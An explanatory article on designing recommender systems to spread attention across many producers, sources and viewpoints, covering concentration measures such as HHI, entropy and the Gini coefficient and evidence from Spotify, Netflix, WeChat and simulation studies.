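# Optimizing AI systems for the diversity of producers, sources and viewpoints instead of total engagement

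## What does it mean to optimize for ecosystem diversity, and how is it measured?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as videos in a YouTube feed, songs in a Spotify playlist or products suggested by Amazon. Most rank items by predicted *engagement*, meaning user activity such as clicks, plays, watch time and return visits. Users see only a small part of any large catalogue, so the ranking also determines which musicians, publishers and sellers find an audience. Researchers call the users, producers and platform together an *ecosystem* because the behaviour of each depends on the others. For example, musicians who find no listeners may stop uploading, which leaves listeners with less to choose from.

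Optimizing for ecosystem diversity means giving a system the goal of keeping attention spread over many producers, sources or viewpoints in the long term, in addition to the goal of engagement. This is also relevant to search engines, chatbots and shopping agents that pick a handful of sources or sellers for each answer. "Diversity" has several meanings here, and a system can do well on one while doing badly on another.

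### How a recommender fills a feed

A typical recommender gathers candidates, scores them, and then orders the list.

The candidate step exists because the largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, and a single ranking model cannot evaluate them all for every request (*Agentic AI*, 2026). A model that needs less computation therefore first picks a few hundred to a few thousand plausible items. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual method. The system uses past behaviour to learn a list of numbers $p_u$ for each user and $q_i$ for each item, then estimates how well they match with the inner product $s(u,i)=p_u^\top q_i$.

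Scoring is the core of the process. It is unusually visible at X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version and found that the system gathers about 1,700 posts per request. For each post a model predicts 15 probabilities, one for each kind of response (a like, a reply, a repost and so on). The base score is their weighted sum:

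$$S=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of response $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The 2025 code did not contain the weights X actually used. For the 2023 version, Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and they note that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0.

A made-up example shows how much a ranking can depend on one weight. Post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, while post B has 0.5%, 3% and 30%. With a reply weight of 13.5, A scores 0.33 and B about 0.25. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the other two weights stay the same, A scores 0.16 and B about 0.21, so B now ranks first even though the forecasts haven't changed. Li and Gao describe estimating the probabilities as a forecasting task and setting the weights as a judgment by the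 platform.

Once items are scored, many platforms *re-rank* them instead of simply sorting by score: they compare the top items with one another and change the order to suit the list as a whole. Diversity usually enters at this step because it is a property of sets of items, not of single items, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. According to X's (2026) description of its newer system, for example, the ranking model scores each post without regard to the other candidates, and a separate "author diversity" step then lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author.

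That step works within one feed. If a million feeds each showed the same ten authors once, no author would repeat in any of them, and the rule would have nothing to correct. Re-ranking also cannot bring back variety that the candidate step has already lost, a limit noted by Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*

### What total engagement leaves out

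Add up the scores of everything the system shows to everyone, and the result is the aggregate engagement the platform expects:

$$E=\sum_{u}\;\sum_{i\in L_u}\;\sum_k w_k\,p_k(u,i)$$

where $L_u$ is the list of items that user $u$ sees. The producer's identity appears nowhere in this sum. A million plays count the same whether they go to one band or to ten thousand.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes most practical recommenders as "local" and "myopic", meaning that they find the best match for each user now without accounting for future effects or effects on anyone else. In the paper's simplified model, this rule gives user $u$ the creator with the highest affinity, $c^*(u)=\arg\max_c u\cdot c$. If preferences are known perfectly and the set of creators never changes, no other rule produces a greater total benefit for users. The case for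 an ecosystem objective arises when creators can leave or change what they make.

In its simplest form such an objective replaces $E$ with

$$E+\lambda D$$

where $D$ is some measure of diversity and $\lambda$ is the most engagement the platform will give up for one more unit of it. A platform could instead impose a hard rule on every list. De Pasquale and colleagues, whose concern is fairness to users and creators, prefer the softer form, applied over a stretch of time, since enforcing balance at every single recommendation may cost a lot of short-term engagement.

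### Multistakeholder recommendation

Diversity of producers is part of a wider programme called *multistakeholder recommendation*, which means designing and judging a recommender by its effects on producers and others as well as on users. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) dates the term to 2017, though the ideas behind it are older. *Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2020) traces "stakeholder" to the early 1960s, when it appeared as a play on "stockholder". It defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the delivery of recommendations. It also draws on the economics of two-sided markets, which Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole set out in 2003. A business like eBay creates value by bringing buyers and sellers together, so it has to keep both groups.

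Academic work on recommenders was slow to take this up, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues offer a historical reason. The first systems recommended newsgroup posts, films and music but took no part in selling them, so researchers considered only the user. They add that commercial systems have regularly pursued broader aims.

Burke and colleagues extend the basic scheme of consumers, providers and the platform to include parties upstream and downstream of the recommendation. In music streaming, a songwriter who earns royalties from someone else's recording is upstream, and a concert venue is downstream. These parties can want different things. In one hypothetical example from Burke and colleagues, the service earns more by favouring popular artists, which hurts lesser-known ones who are trying to build an audience.

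Burke and colleagues stress that *evaluating* a system for several groups does not imply *optimizing* it for them, since a platform may audit how its sellers fare without ever using the results to change the algorithm. Serving producers also does not necessarily mean keeping many of them. A streaming service that considered the interests of ten large record labels, and no other producers, would still be weighing interests other than the listener's.

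### Diverse in what, and for whom?

Producers, sources and viewpoints are easy to confuse. A *producer* is anyone who supplies what the system shows, such as an artist, a publisher or a seller. A *source* is the outlet or website an item or cited claim comes from. If one company owns ten news sites, a feed that draws on all ten has ten sources but one producer. If ten independent sites reprint the same agency report, the feed has ten producers and ten sources but perhaps only one viewpoint. A single newspaper can supply several viewpoints if its opinion writers disagree. A platform can identify producers and sources from its own records, but it has to infer viewpoints from content, so viewpoint diversity needs separate measures.

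Diversity can also be measured at two levels. *Individual diversity* is the variety of items that one user sees or consumes. *Aggregate diversity* is how evenly the attention of all users combined is spread across producers. In an early paper on aggregate diversity, *Improving aggregate recommendation diversity using ranking-based techniques* (2012), Adomavicius and Kwon observed that most recommender research had focused on accuracy and had often overlooked diversity.

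Take two listeners who each hear one artist, a different one each. Individual diversity is one, and together they hear two artists. Now let both hear the same ten. Individual diversity rises to ten and so does the total, but the differences between the listeners have vanished. With a hundred listeners the two levels pull in opposite directions:

| | Artists per listener | Artists with an audience |
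|---|---|---|
| 100 listeners, each with a different single artist | 1 | 100 |
| 100 listeners who all hear the same ten artists | 10 | 10 |

Moving from the upper row to the lower one makes what each listener hears ten times as varied, but ninety artists lose all their listeners. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shop that shows every customer the same five dissimilar best-sellers. Each list is diverse, but all the sales go to those five items. Averaging individual diversity over all users therefore does not give aggregate diversity.

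Ecologists have a tidy way to connect the levels. They multiply the average diversity within each plot of a forest by the diversity between plots to get the diversity of the whole forest, a scheme that van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, sets out as

$$D_\gamma=D_\alpha\times D_\beta$$

If we treat listeners as plots, the table's upper row is $100=1\times100$ and its lower row is $10=10\times1$. Recommender researchers sometimes use variances instead. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) defines intra-user diversity as the average spread of genres within one person's consumption, and inter-user diversity as the variance of people's average genres.

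Studies of real systems have reported individual diversity rising while collective diversity falls. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) call this pattern the "diversity paradox" in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*.

### Measuring concentration: five producers

Measuring aggregate diversity starts with calculating each producer's share of attention. Attention can mean plays, watch time, sales or *exposure*, which is usually a count of appearances with more weight for higher positions. These measures give different results, because attention concentrates at the top of a list and small differences in score can become large differences in visibility. Suppose five producers have shares of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, written $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with $n=5$.

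**Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI).** Square the shares and add them:

$$\text{HHI}=\sum_i p_i^2=0.36+0.04+0.01+0.0025+0.0025=0.415$$

This is the chance that two random draws, say two plays, belong to the same producer. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) notes that ecologists call the same quantity Simpson's index when it measures the chance that two animals belong to the same species. It ranges from $1/n$, when all $n$ producers have equal shares, to 1.

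**Effective number.** Dividing 1 by the HHI gives $1/0.415\approx2.4$. Attention is as concentrated as it would be with about 2.4 producers of equal size.

**Entropy.** Shannon entropy, from information theory, measures how hard it is to guess which producer a random play belongs to:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\approx1.16$$

Few people have an intuition for 1.16. Raising $e$ to that power turns it into another effective number, $e^{1.16}\approx3.2$.

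**Gini coefficient.** Sort the shares from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest, and compute

$$G=\frac{2}{n}\sum_i i\,p_{(i)}-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

The sum is $1(0.05)+2(0.05)+3(0.10)+4(0.20)+5(0.60)=4.25$, which gives $G=1.7-1.2=0.5$. With five producers, $G$ ranges from 0, when shares are equal, to 0.8, so 0.5 represents more inequality than it would on a scale from 0 to 1.

So are there five producers here, or 3.2, or 2.4? All three figures belong to one family, the *Hill numbers*, for which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula:

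$$D_q=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At $q=0$ the result is the number of producers, in the limit as $q$ approaches 1 it is the entropy-based number, and at $q=2$ it is $1/\text{HHI}$. The higher $q$ is, the more the result depends on the biggest shares. When $q$ is infinite, the result is 1 divided by the largest share, here $1/0.6\approx1.7$.

The figures of 3.2 and 2.4 differ because the two measures weight producers differently. The HHI squares each share, which shrinks small shares the most, so the leader accounts for 87% of the HHI and the two smallest producers together for about 1%. In the entropy, the leader contributes about 26%, and so do the two smallest producers combined. The HHI therefore suits an analyst who worries about one dominant firm, but is less suited to one who worries about small producers, because it barely changes when their shares change.

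The Gini coefficient answers a different question, and the difference matters most when producers leave. The table compares the example with three variations.

| Attention shares (%) | Producers | HHI | 1/HHI | Entropy-based number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.415 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 45, 45, 10 | 3 | 0.415 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.23 |
| 67, 22, 11 (the two smallest have left) | 3 | 0.506 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
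| 30, 30, 10, 10, 5, 5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 10 | 0.208 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 0.50 |

The market with shares of 45, 45 and 10 has the same HHI as the original market of five, so nobody could tell the two apart by HHI alone.

The row in which the two smallest producers quit is more troubling. The other three split the audience of the two that quit in proportion to their own size. Both effective numbers fall, but the Gini coefficient improves from 0.50 to 0.37 because the remaining producers are closer in size than the original five were. If the analyst keeps those two in the calculation with shares of zero, the Gini coefficient is 0.62. Readers therefore learn little from a reported Gini coefficient unless they know whether it includes producers with no audience.

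The last row adds a second, separate set of five producers with the same proportions as the first. Intuitively, this doubles the diversity, and both effective numbers double too. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves this "replication principle" for all Hill numbers. It is a good reason to report effective numbers, since the Gini coefficient does not change and raw entropy rises only from 1.16 to 1.85.

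### Variety, balance and disparity

Splitting diversity into parts resolves much of the disagreement. Van Dam separates *variety*, the number of different types; *balance*, how evenly attention is divided among them; and *disparity*, how different the types are from one another.

A plain count and *coverage*, the percentage of a catalogue that the system recommends at least once, capture only variety. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, treats the Gini coefficient as an indicator of balance, not variety, which is consistent with how it behaves when producers leave. The HHI, entropy and the effective numbers built on them combine variety with balance. None of these measures captures disparity, so five near-identical pop acts and five musicians from unrelated traditions get the same HHI if their shares match.

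Bringing disparity in requires a judgment of how similar any two producers are. The best-known index of this kind, Rao–Stirling diversity, is the average difference between two random draws:

$$\Delta=\sum_{i,j}(1-s_{ij})\,p_i\,p_j$$

where $s_{ij}$ runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and the sum covers all ordered pairs. If the five producers in the example have nothing in common, $\Delta=1-0.415=0.585$. If the two largest are near copies of each other, with a similarity of 0.9, it drops to 0.369, and the HHI does not move.

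The main weakness of Rao–Stirling diversity is how the similarities $s_{ij}$ are chosen. Van Dam objects that there are many ways to compute them from the same data and that the choice is ad hoc. He also shows that pairwise similarities can miss differences in how the whole set overlaps. In his example, three industries each employ three occupations, and every pair of industries has one occupation in common. There are seven occupations in total if all three industries share the same one, and six if each pair shares a different one. Rao–Stirling diversity is identical in the two cases. Van Dam's own measure, which looks at overlap across the whole set, is 2.08 in the first case and 1.89 in the second. The gap is modest, but for news it would distinguish three outlets that all carry the same story from three where each pair shares a different story.

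Ignoring similarity also creates a practical problem. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists requirements for a diversity measure, including that merging two identical types should not change the result. A plain Hill number does not meet this requirement when the data list the two types separately, so a producer who splits into two accounts raises the measured diversity.

### A means or an end

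Platforms already diversify their feeds, and *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes re-ranking for diversity as "typically instrumental to better long-term engagement". Bengani and colleagues collected the platforms' stated reasons: Instagram wants to avoid showing several posts in a row from one person, TikTok wants to offer people new categories of content, and Spotify wants to help listeners discover new music and to spread consumption across artists.

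*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows that an objective that doesn't include diversity can still produce diverse recommendations. Suppose someone will watch one film tonight, wants a comedy with 60% probability and a drama with 40%, and sees two suggestions. Two comedies give them what they want 60% of the time, while a comedy and a drama always do. But a system that counts every matching suggestion, without accounting for the fact that the person will watch only one, expects 1.2 matches from two comedies and 1.0 from the mixed pair, so it recommends two comedies. Here the narrow list comes from a poor model of what the user can consume, and correcting the model is enough to make the list diverse.

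This reasoning supports variety for each viewer but gives no reason to care who made the films. The instrumental case for having many *producers* is based on supply. Platforms need to attract smaller and newer creators, and Boutilier and colleagues argue that ignoring creators' incentives can damage the system's later ability to serve users. A company that accepts this may protect producers only to protect its own future engagement.

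Others value diversity for reasons that do not depend on engagement. Bengani and colleagues list informed citizens, inclusive public debate, and preventing large companies from dominating the media. De Pasquale and colleagues hold that interventions on behalf of creators can serve ethical aims and long-term performance at the same time. When they do, the motive makes little difference to the design.

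Whether someone values diversity as an end or only as a means to engagement matters once more diversity would lower engagement even in the long run. In the objective $E+\lambda D$, with $E$ now counted over the whole future, someone who values diversity only as a means sets $\lambda$ to zero because $E$ already includes any benefit, while someone who values it as an end sets $\lambda$ above zero and accepts the lost engagement. In practice $E$ covers weeks, not decades, so a purely commercial company may still add a diversity term as a stand-in for engagement it cannot yet measure. An outsider who finds such a term in the code cannot tell from the term alone why the company added it.

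## Do recommender systems concentrate attention on fewer producers?

A diversity term has little to correct if ordinary recommenders already spread attention widely. Economists and computer scientists have argued for about twenty years over whether they do. Some expect recommenders to send more people to the same hits, while others expect them to help people find obscure things they like. Experiments on real platforms have found both effects, partly because they compared different things.

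### How popularity feeds on itself

A recommender learns from what people have chosen, and what they choose next depends partly on what it shows them. Barlacchi and colleagues call this cycle a *feedback loop*. Suppose two equally good songs have 60 and 40 plays, and listeners play whatever the system shows them. If the system shows each song in proportion to its past plays, the first song gets about 60 of the next 100 plays, and its share stays at about 60%. If the system shows only the leader, the first song gets all 100, and its share rises to 80% (160 of 200 plays). So an early lead can last or grow even if it came from luck.

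A shortage of data adds to the problem. *Popularity bias* is the tendency of a system to over-recommend popular items because it has more data on them. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, show how it can arise even in a system that uses its data correctly. In their model, title $j$ has a general popularity $\mu_j$, and viewer $i$ has a personal taste for it, $\theta_{ij}$, so its true appeal to that viewer is $\mu_j+\theta_{ij}$. The platform knows $\mu_j$ but gets only a noisy signal of the taste, $\eta_{ij}$. Its best estimate of the appeal is

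$$s_{ij}=\mu_j+w_j\,\eta_{ij},\qquad w_j=\frac{\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}{1+\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ reflects how much data the title has generated, $\delta$ is the quality of the technology and $\sigma^2$ is how much tastes vary. When data are scarce, $w_j$ is close to zero, and the system falls back on general popularity.

In an example with invented numbers and $\sigma^2=1$, a blockbuster scores 2.0 for two viewers who have no special taste for it. Each would prefer another film, with a true appeal of 2.5, and the signals of their tastes happen to be accurate.

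| Viewer's favourite | Popularity $\mu$ | Taste $\theta$ | Data $\lambda$ | Score at $\delta=1$ | Score at $\delta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately popular film | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.20 |
| Obscure film | 0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

At first both viewers get the blockbuster. With technology four times as good, the first viewer gets the film they prefer, while the second still gets the blockbuster. If people watch what the system recommends, the blockbuster also generates more data, which makes the system less likely to recommend the other films in the next round. The formula leaves out this feedback because it holds $\lambda_j$ fixed.

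Popularity bias therefore gives a reason to expect concentration, and also a reason to expect less of it as algorithms improve.

### Early evidence in both directions

Aridor and colleagues cite an experiment with an artificial music market by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) as evidence that information about popularity can concentrate more attention on superstars, even without a learning algorithm. They credit Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) with showing that popularity bias in classic recommendation algorithms can also concentrate total consumption. But they also cite Tucker and Zhang (2011), who found that popularity information can help niche products when people's tastes differ.

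*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, describes a large 2019 field test of personalization on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, each subscriber's home screen had a shelf of ten podcasts in the second slot. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group saw ten that a neural network had picked using their music listening and demographic information.

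Personalization increased podcast plays per user by 29%. The whole increase came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast: the share who played at least one went from 4.8% to about 6.5%. The effect on diversity depended on the level:

- **Individual diversity fell.** Among people who would have listened under either system, the entropy of the podcast categories they played was about 11% lower.
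- **Listeners became less alike.** A measure of how far each listener's mix of categories lay from the group average rose by 6%.
- **Attention spread over more podcasts.** The Gini coefficient of plays across podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

Individual diversity fell while collective diversity rose, the reverse of the "diversity paradox". A person with one strong interest got more of it, but people's interests differed, so together they reached more podcasts.

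The control group favoured this result, because everyone in it from the same demographic group saw the same ten hits, and almost any personalized list would have spread attention more widely. The Gini figure covers only the 1,000 most-played podcasts in each demographic group, so it leaves out podcasts with few or no listeners. The effects shrank quickly when the test ended, but Spotify had briefly withdrawn the shelf and relaunched it in a less prominent place. Five of the six researchers worked at Spotify or were interns there.

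Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found the opposite in a randomized experiment at an online retailer, where introducing a recommender reduced aggregate diversity and left individual diversity unchanged or higher. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm, the setting and the measure could each explain the difference. They mainly measured categories of content, whereas Lee and Hosanagar measured sales of products. This difference in measurement can't be the full explanation, because concentration on Spotify also fell when Holtz and colleagues counted individual podcasts.

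### The Netflix experiment

In the largest recent test of what happens when a good recommender gets better, Aridor and colleagues analysed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the treatment group had the normal Netflix service, which engineers kept improving. Companies call this design a *holdback* because they hold new features back from a small group to measure their combined effect.

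The updates included new model designs, different weights on user actions such as plays and ratings, specialized rankers for parts of the interface, and new input data. Netflix designed none of them to favour less popular titles, so this test differs from experiments that deliberately shift exposure. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing on Netflix.

The researchers called the top 5% of titles by plays "superstars", the bottom half the "long-tail", and the 45% in between the "middle-tail". Compared with the frozen system, the improving one produced these changes:

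| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of sessions' first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Superstar titles lost share in both recommendations and plays. Most of that share went to the middle tail, and the long tail's share barely changed. The shift was largest for the most popular superstars.

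The HHI can be converted into an effective number of titles, which is how many equally popular titles would produce the same concentration. If that number started at 200, the 1.2% fall in the HHI for plays would raise it to about 202, and the fall for recommendations would raise it to 212. The change was smaller for plays, probably because people also search for titles and continue series they have already started.

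The extra diversity doesn't seem to have come with worse recommendations. Viewers watched 1.3% more titles either to the end or for a set number of minutes, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. However, the average play was no better, and it was slightly worse on two measures: the share of plays that lasted 30 minutes and the share that earned a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues think this may be because people who watch more titles get to ones they like less. When they tried to separate this effect from changes in the quality of recommendations, they could not tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse matches.

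#### Why the middle-tail gained

To explain the pattern, Aridor and colleagues imagine a catalogue of three titles: a superstar $S$, a middle-tail title $M$ and a long-tail title $L$. Let $p_M$ be the share of viewers who like $M$ best and $q_M$ the probability that the system recognizes such a viewer, and define $p_L$ and $q_L$ likewise. When the system fails to recognize a viewer's favourite, it recommends the superstar. The shares of recommendations are then

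$$f_M=p_Mq_M,\qquad f_L=p_Lq_L,\qquad f_S=1-p_Mq_M-p_Lq_L$$

Suppose that, of 100 viewers, 60 like the superstar best, 30 the middle-tail title and 10 the long-tail title. If the system recognizes half of the middle-tail fans and a tenth of the long-tail fans, and recommends the superstar to everyone else, it recommends the middle-tail title to 15 people, the long-tail title to 1 and the superstar to 84. Of those 84 people, 24 would rather watch something else. If better technology raises the two recognition rates to 60% and 12%, the middle-tail title gains 3 recommendations, the long-tail title gains 0.2 and the superstar loses 3.2.

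Total viewing rises because some people had watched nothing when the system showed them the superstar. Fans of the superstar are no worse off, since the system already served them well.

This model assumes that the middle tail gains most from an improvement in technology. The formula with $\delta$ and $\lambda_j$ supports this when technology is in a middle range, so that the system already serves superstar fans well but still misses many middle-tail fans. With poorer technology, superstars gain most. With very good technology, the long tail benefits instead, because the middle tail has little left to gain. Aridor and colleagues believe that Netflix is in the middle range.

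#### How far the result reaches

All the researchers worked at Netflix during the project. Their HHI treats each title as a separate producer, so a studio with thirty shows counts as thirty producers. If viewing moved from a studio's biggest hit to its less popular shows, the HHI would fall even though the studio's share of viewing had not changed.

Netflix also chooses which films and series to offer, so even its least-watched title has passed a selection process that a new YouTube channel doesn't face.

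The experiment compared two groups over the same 60 days. Viewing was less concentrated under the newer system than under the frozen one, but it could have become more concentrated in both groups during that time.

### Compared with simpler recommenders

Two months of updates is a small change to a mature system. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender altogether. They fitted a statistical model of viewing choices to 35 days of data from about 2 million US subscribers, who had around 7,000 titles to choose from. In simplified form, the appeal of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

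$$u_{ijt}=A_{it}\cdot B_j+\beta_jR_{ijt}+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The first term is how well the title fits the user's taste, which the model estimates from what the user has watched. $R_{ijt}$ is 1 if Netflix recommends the title and 0 if it doesn't, so $\beta_j$ is the boost from a recommendation. The full version uses different boosts for different parts of the page. The last term represents chance. After fitting the model, the researchers could substitute other lists of recommendations and calculate what people would watch.

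| Replacement for the current system | Engagement | HHI | Effective number of titles | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | +2.6% | −0.7% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −30% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | −27% | +1.1% |

The effective numbers here are calculated from the HHI changes that Zielnicki and colleagues report. *Matrix factorization*, which matches lists of numbers for users and items, stands in for what Netflix used around 2015.

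Whether the current Netflix system concentrates viewing therefore depends on what it is compared with. It spreads viewing far more widely than a list of hits or the older kind of algorithm, but slightly less widely than random recommendations. The surprisingly small difference from random recommendations suggests that most of the concentration comes from what people already want to watch. But the model infers those preferences from viewing on Netflix, so past recommendations may have helped form them.

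The Gini coefficient hardly changes when everyone sees the same hits, even though the HHI rises by more than 40%. Zielnicki and colleagues explain that the popular list concentrates attention on a small group of about equally dominant titles.

They also examined why people are more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them, comparing viewers who got a recommendation with the average viewer who didn't. About 51% of the gap in viewing arose because the system picked people who were already likely to watch, and another 42% because those people responded more strongly to the recommendation than an average viewer would. The basic effect of showing the title to anyone accounted for only 7%. This targeting helped moderately popular titles most, in line with the holdback experiment.

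To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment that made some categories of titles more prominent and others less so. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. That is good support for predictions about small changes, but replacing the entire recommender is a much larger change. The matrix-factorization benchmark was also a basic, untuned version, so the comparison may exaggerate how much Netflix has improved. Most of the researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company.

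### What happens when the loop runs for years

Field experiments are short, so researchers use simulations to study longer feedback loops. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started with the real purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two more years. For each purchase, a simulated customer either picked from the recommender's list of 20 items or chose independently. The recommender regularly retrained on the resulting data. The simulations varied the *adoption rate*, the probability that a customer picks from the list, from 0 to 100%.

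Most of the algorithms tested made each customer's purchases more diverse but total purchases more concentrated. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, had the strongest effect. At full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular items and reduced collective diversity by 28%. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate algorithm tested, left collective diversity about the same at full adoption as with no recommendations. Customers' purchases became 110% more similar to one another under LightGCN and 33% less similar under NeuMF.

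A 2026 study by Barlacchi and colleagues added listening data from the music service Last.fm and found that the same type of algorithm had different effects in the two markets. On Amazon, full adoption of an algorithm called SpectralCF raised the Gini coefficient across items from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm, adoption made much less difference, and ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, led more people to lesser-known artists.

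In the simulated markets, individual users' consumption became less varied over the months under every algorithm and at every adoption rate, although users who relied more on recommendations started with more variety. Concentration across items also increased, but at a slowing rate. The recommender can't be the only cause of the narrowing, because variety fell even when users adopted no recommendations. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were items popular with everyone and another 40% were their own past favourites, which builds in some repetition.

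The simulations lend some support to the idea that more accurate algorithms concentrate attention less. The three algorithms that concentrated Amazon purchases most in the 2026 study were not among the three most accurate, and on Last.fm, ItemKNN was one of the more accurate algorithms. But in the 2025 study, BPR still reduced collective diversity despite being the second most accurate algorithm.

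These findings are compatible with the Netflix result. The simulations follow an algorithm of fixed design as it learns from data it helped to create, whereas the Netflix experiment compares an improving system with a frozen one. The feedback loop could concentrate attention over time even if each improvement to the algorithm slowed that concentration. The simulated markets are also crude, with no prices or brands. The Amazon items are kinds of product, such as coffee and vitamins, so the simulations can't show which sellers gained.

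### Creators' earnings on open platforms

Almost anyone can become a producer on YouTube or Instagram, but most never build a large audience. Because platforms don't publish what creators earn, *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2026) studies earnings on Patreon, where fans pay creators a subscription. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so a creator's income there largely reflects an audience built elsewhere. The researchers bought earnings data on 104,719 creators for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024, and grouped them by the one outside platform each used.

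They described the upper part of each group's earnings with a *power law*, $p(x)\propto x^{-\alpha}$, where a lower $\alpha$ means more inequality. The last column below, calculated from this formula, shows how many of the creators above a given income earn at least ten times that income.

| Platform (2024) | $\alpha$ | Share earning at least ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.80 | 16% |
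| Instagram | 1.84 | 14% |
| Twitch | 1.93 | 12% |
| Facebook | 1.94 | 11% |
| Patreon only | 2.24 | 6% |
| Twitter/X | 2.35 | 4% |

The very highest earners on most platforms make somewhat less than the formula predicts, and on Twitter/X the formula fits only incomes above about $2,100 a month.

Strauss and colleagues connect these numbers to a simple rich-get-richer rule. With probability $\gamma$, a new view goes to a creator picked at random; otherwise, creators get views in proportion to the attention they already have. This produces a power law with

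$$\alpha=1+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The rule implies that about 26% of views on Twitter/X are random. The lowest $\alpha$ it can produce is 2, which occurs when no views are random. YouTube's $\alpha$ of 1.80 would require a negative probability of random views, so something besides this rule must be adding to the inequality there.

One candidate is that big creators are better at turning viewers into paying subscribers. Strauss and colleagues consider the possibility that earnings grow as attention to the power $1+\beta$. In that case a power law for attention with $\alpha=2$ becomes one for earnings with

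$$\alpha=1+\frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

Setting $\beta=0.25$ gives exactly 1.80. Under these assumptions, a creator with ten times the audience would earn about 18 times as much, even if YouTube distributed attention no more unequally than the basic rule does.

Tracking platforms over time avoids some of the problems of comparing them with each other. Between 2018 and 2024, earnings generally became more concentrated among creators on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook. On Instagram, $\alpha$ fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024, a period in which recommendations may have been replacing posts from accounts that people follow. On Twitter/X, earnings became less concentrated after 2021. But the mix of creators also changed, with the share of Twitter/X creators who made adult content rising from 46% to 58%. Many high earners also hide their income, so Strauss and colleagues had to estimate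 it. They treat algorithms as one of several plausible causes of the changes in concentration.

### Why the studies reach different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing recommender systems with different alternatives. In the podcast test and the Netflix model, personalized systems spread attention more widely than a shared list of hits. In the simulations, they can appear to concentrate attention when compared with people choosing for themselves. Saying that recommenders "increase" or "reduce" diversity means little without stating the alternative.

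*Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) compared algorithmic recommendations with articles shared by friends, randomly assigning 2.1 million users of the Chinese social media platform WeChat to different feeds for two weeks. It counted an article as new to a user if the user had not clicked on its topic in the previous month. The algorithm showed people fewer new topics than their friends did, but the articles people clicked on were more often new under the algorithm, by 2.8% compared with articles shared without any sign of a friend's endorsement. The algorithm was therefore better at finding unfamiliar material that people wanted to read.

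Someone auditing what the feed displayed would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone auditing what people read. Huang and colleagues measured novelty for each user, so neither audit would show whether publishers' shares of attention became more equal.

The quality of the algorithm also matters, but a better algorithm may not help every producer. In the Netflix experiment, better recommendations helped titles that already had a fair number of viewers and did almost nothing for the least-watched half. Open platforms constantly gain new creators with no audience data, who are in an even weaker position than Netflix's least-watched titles. Better algorithms could therefore spread attention more evenly among established producers without helping newcomers.

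None of these experiments could observe how producers respond. The Netflix test, the longest of the three platform experiments described in detail here, lasted 60 days, which is too short to learn whether a studio or musician with a shrinking audience will stop producing.

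## Do AI search, chatbots and shopping agents narrow the range of sources and sellers?

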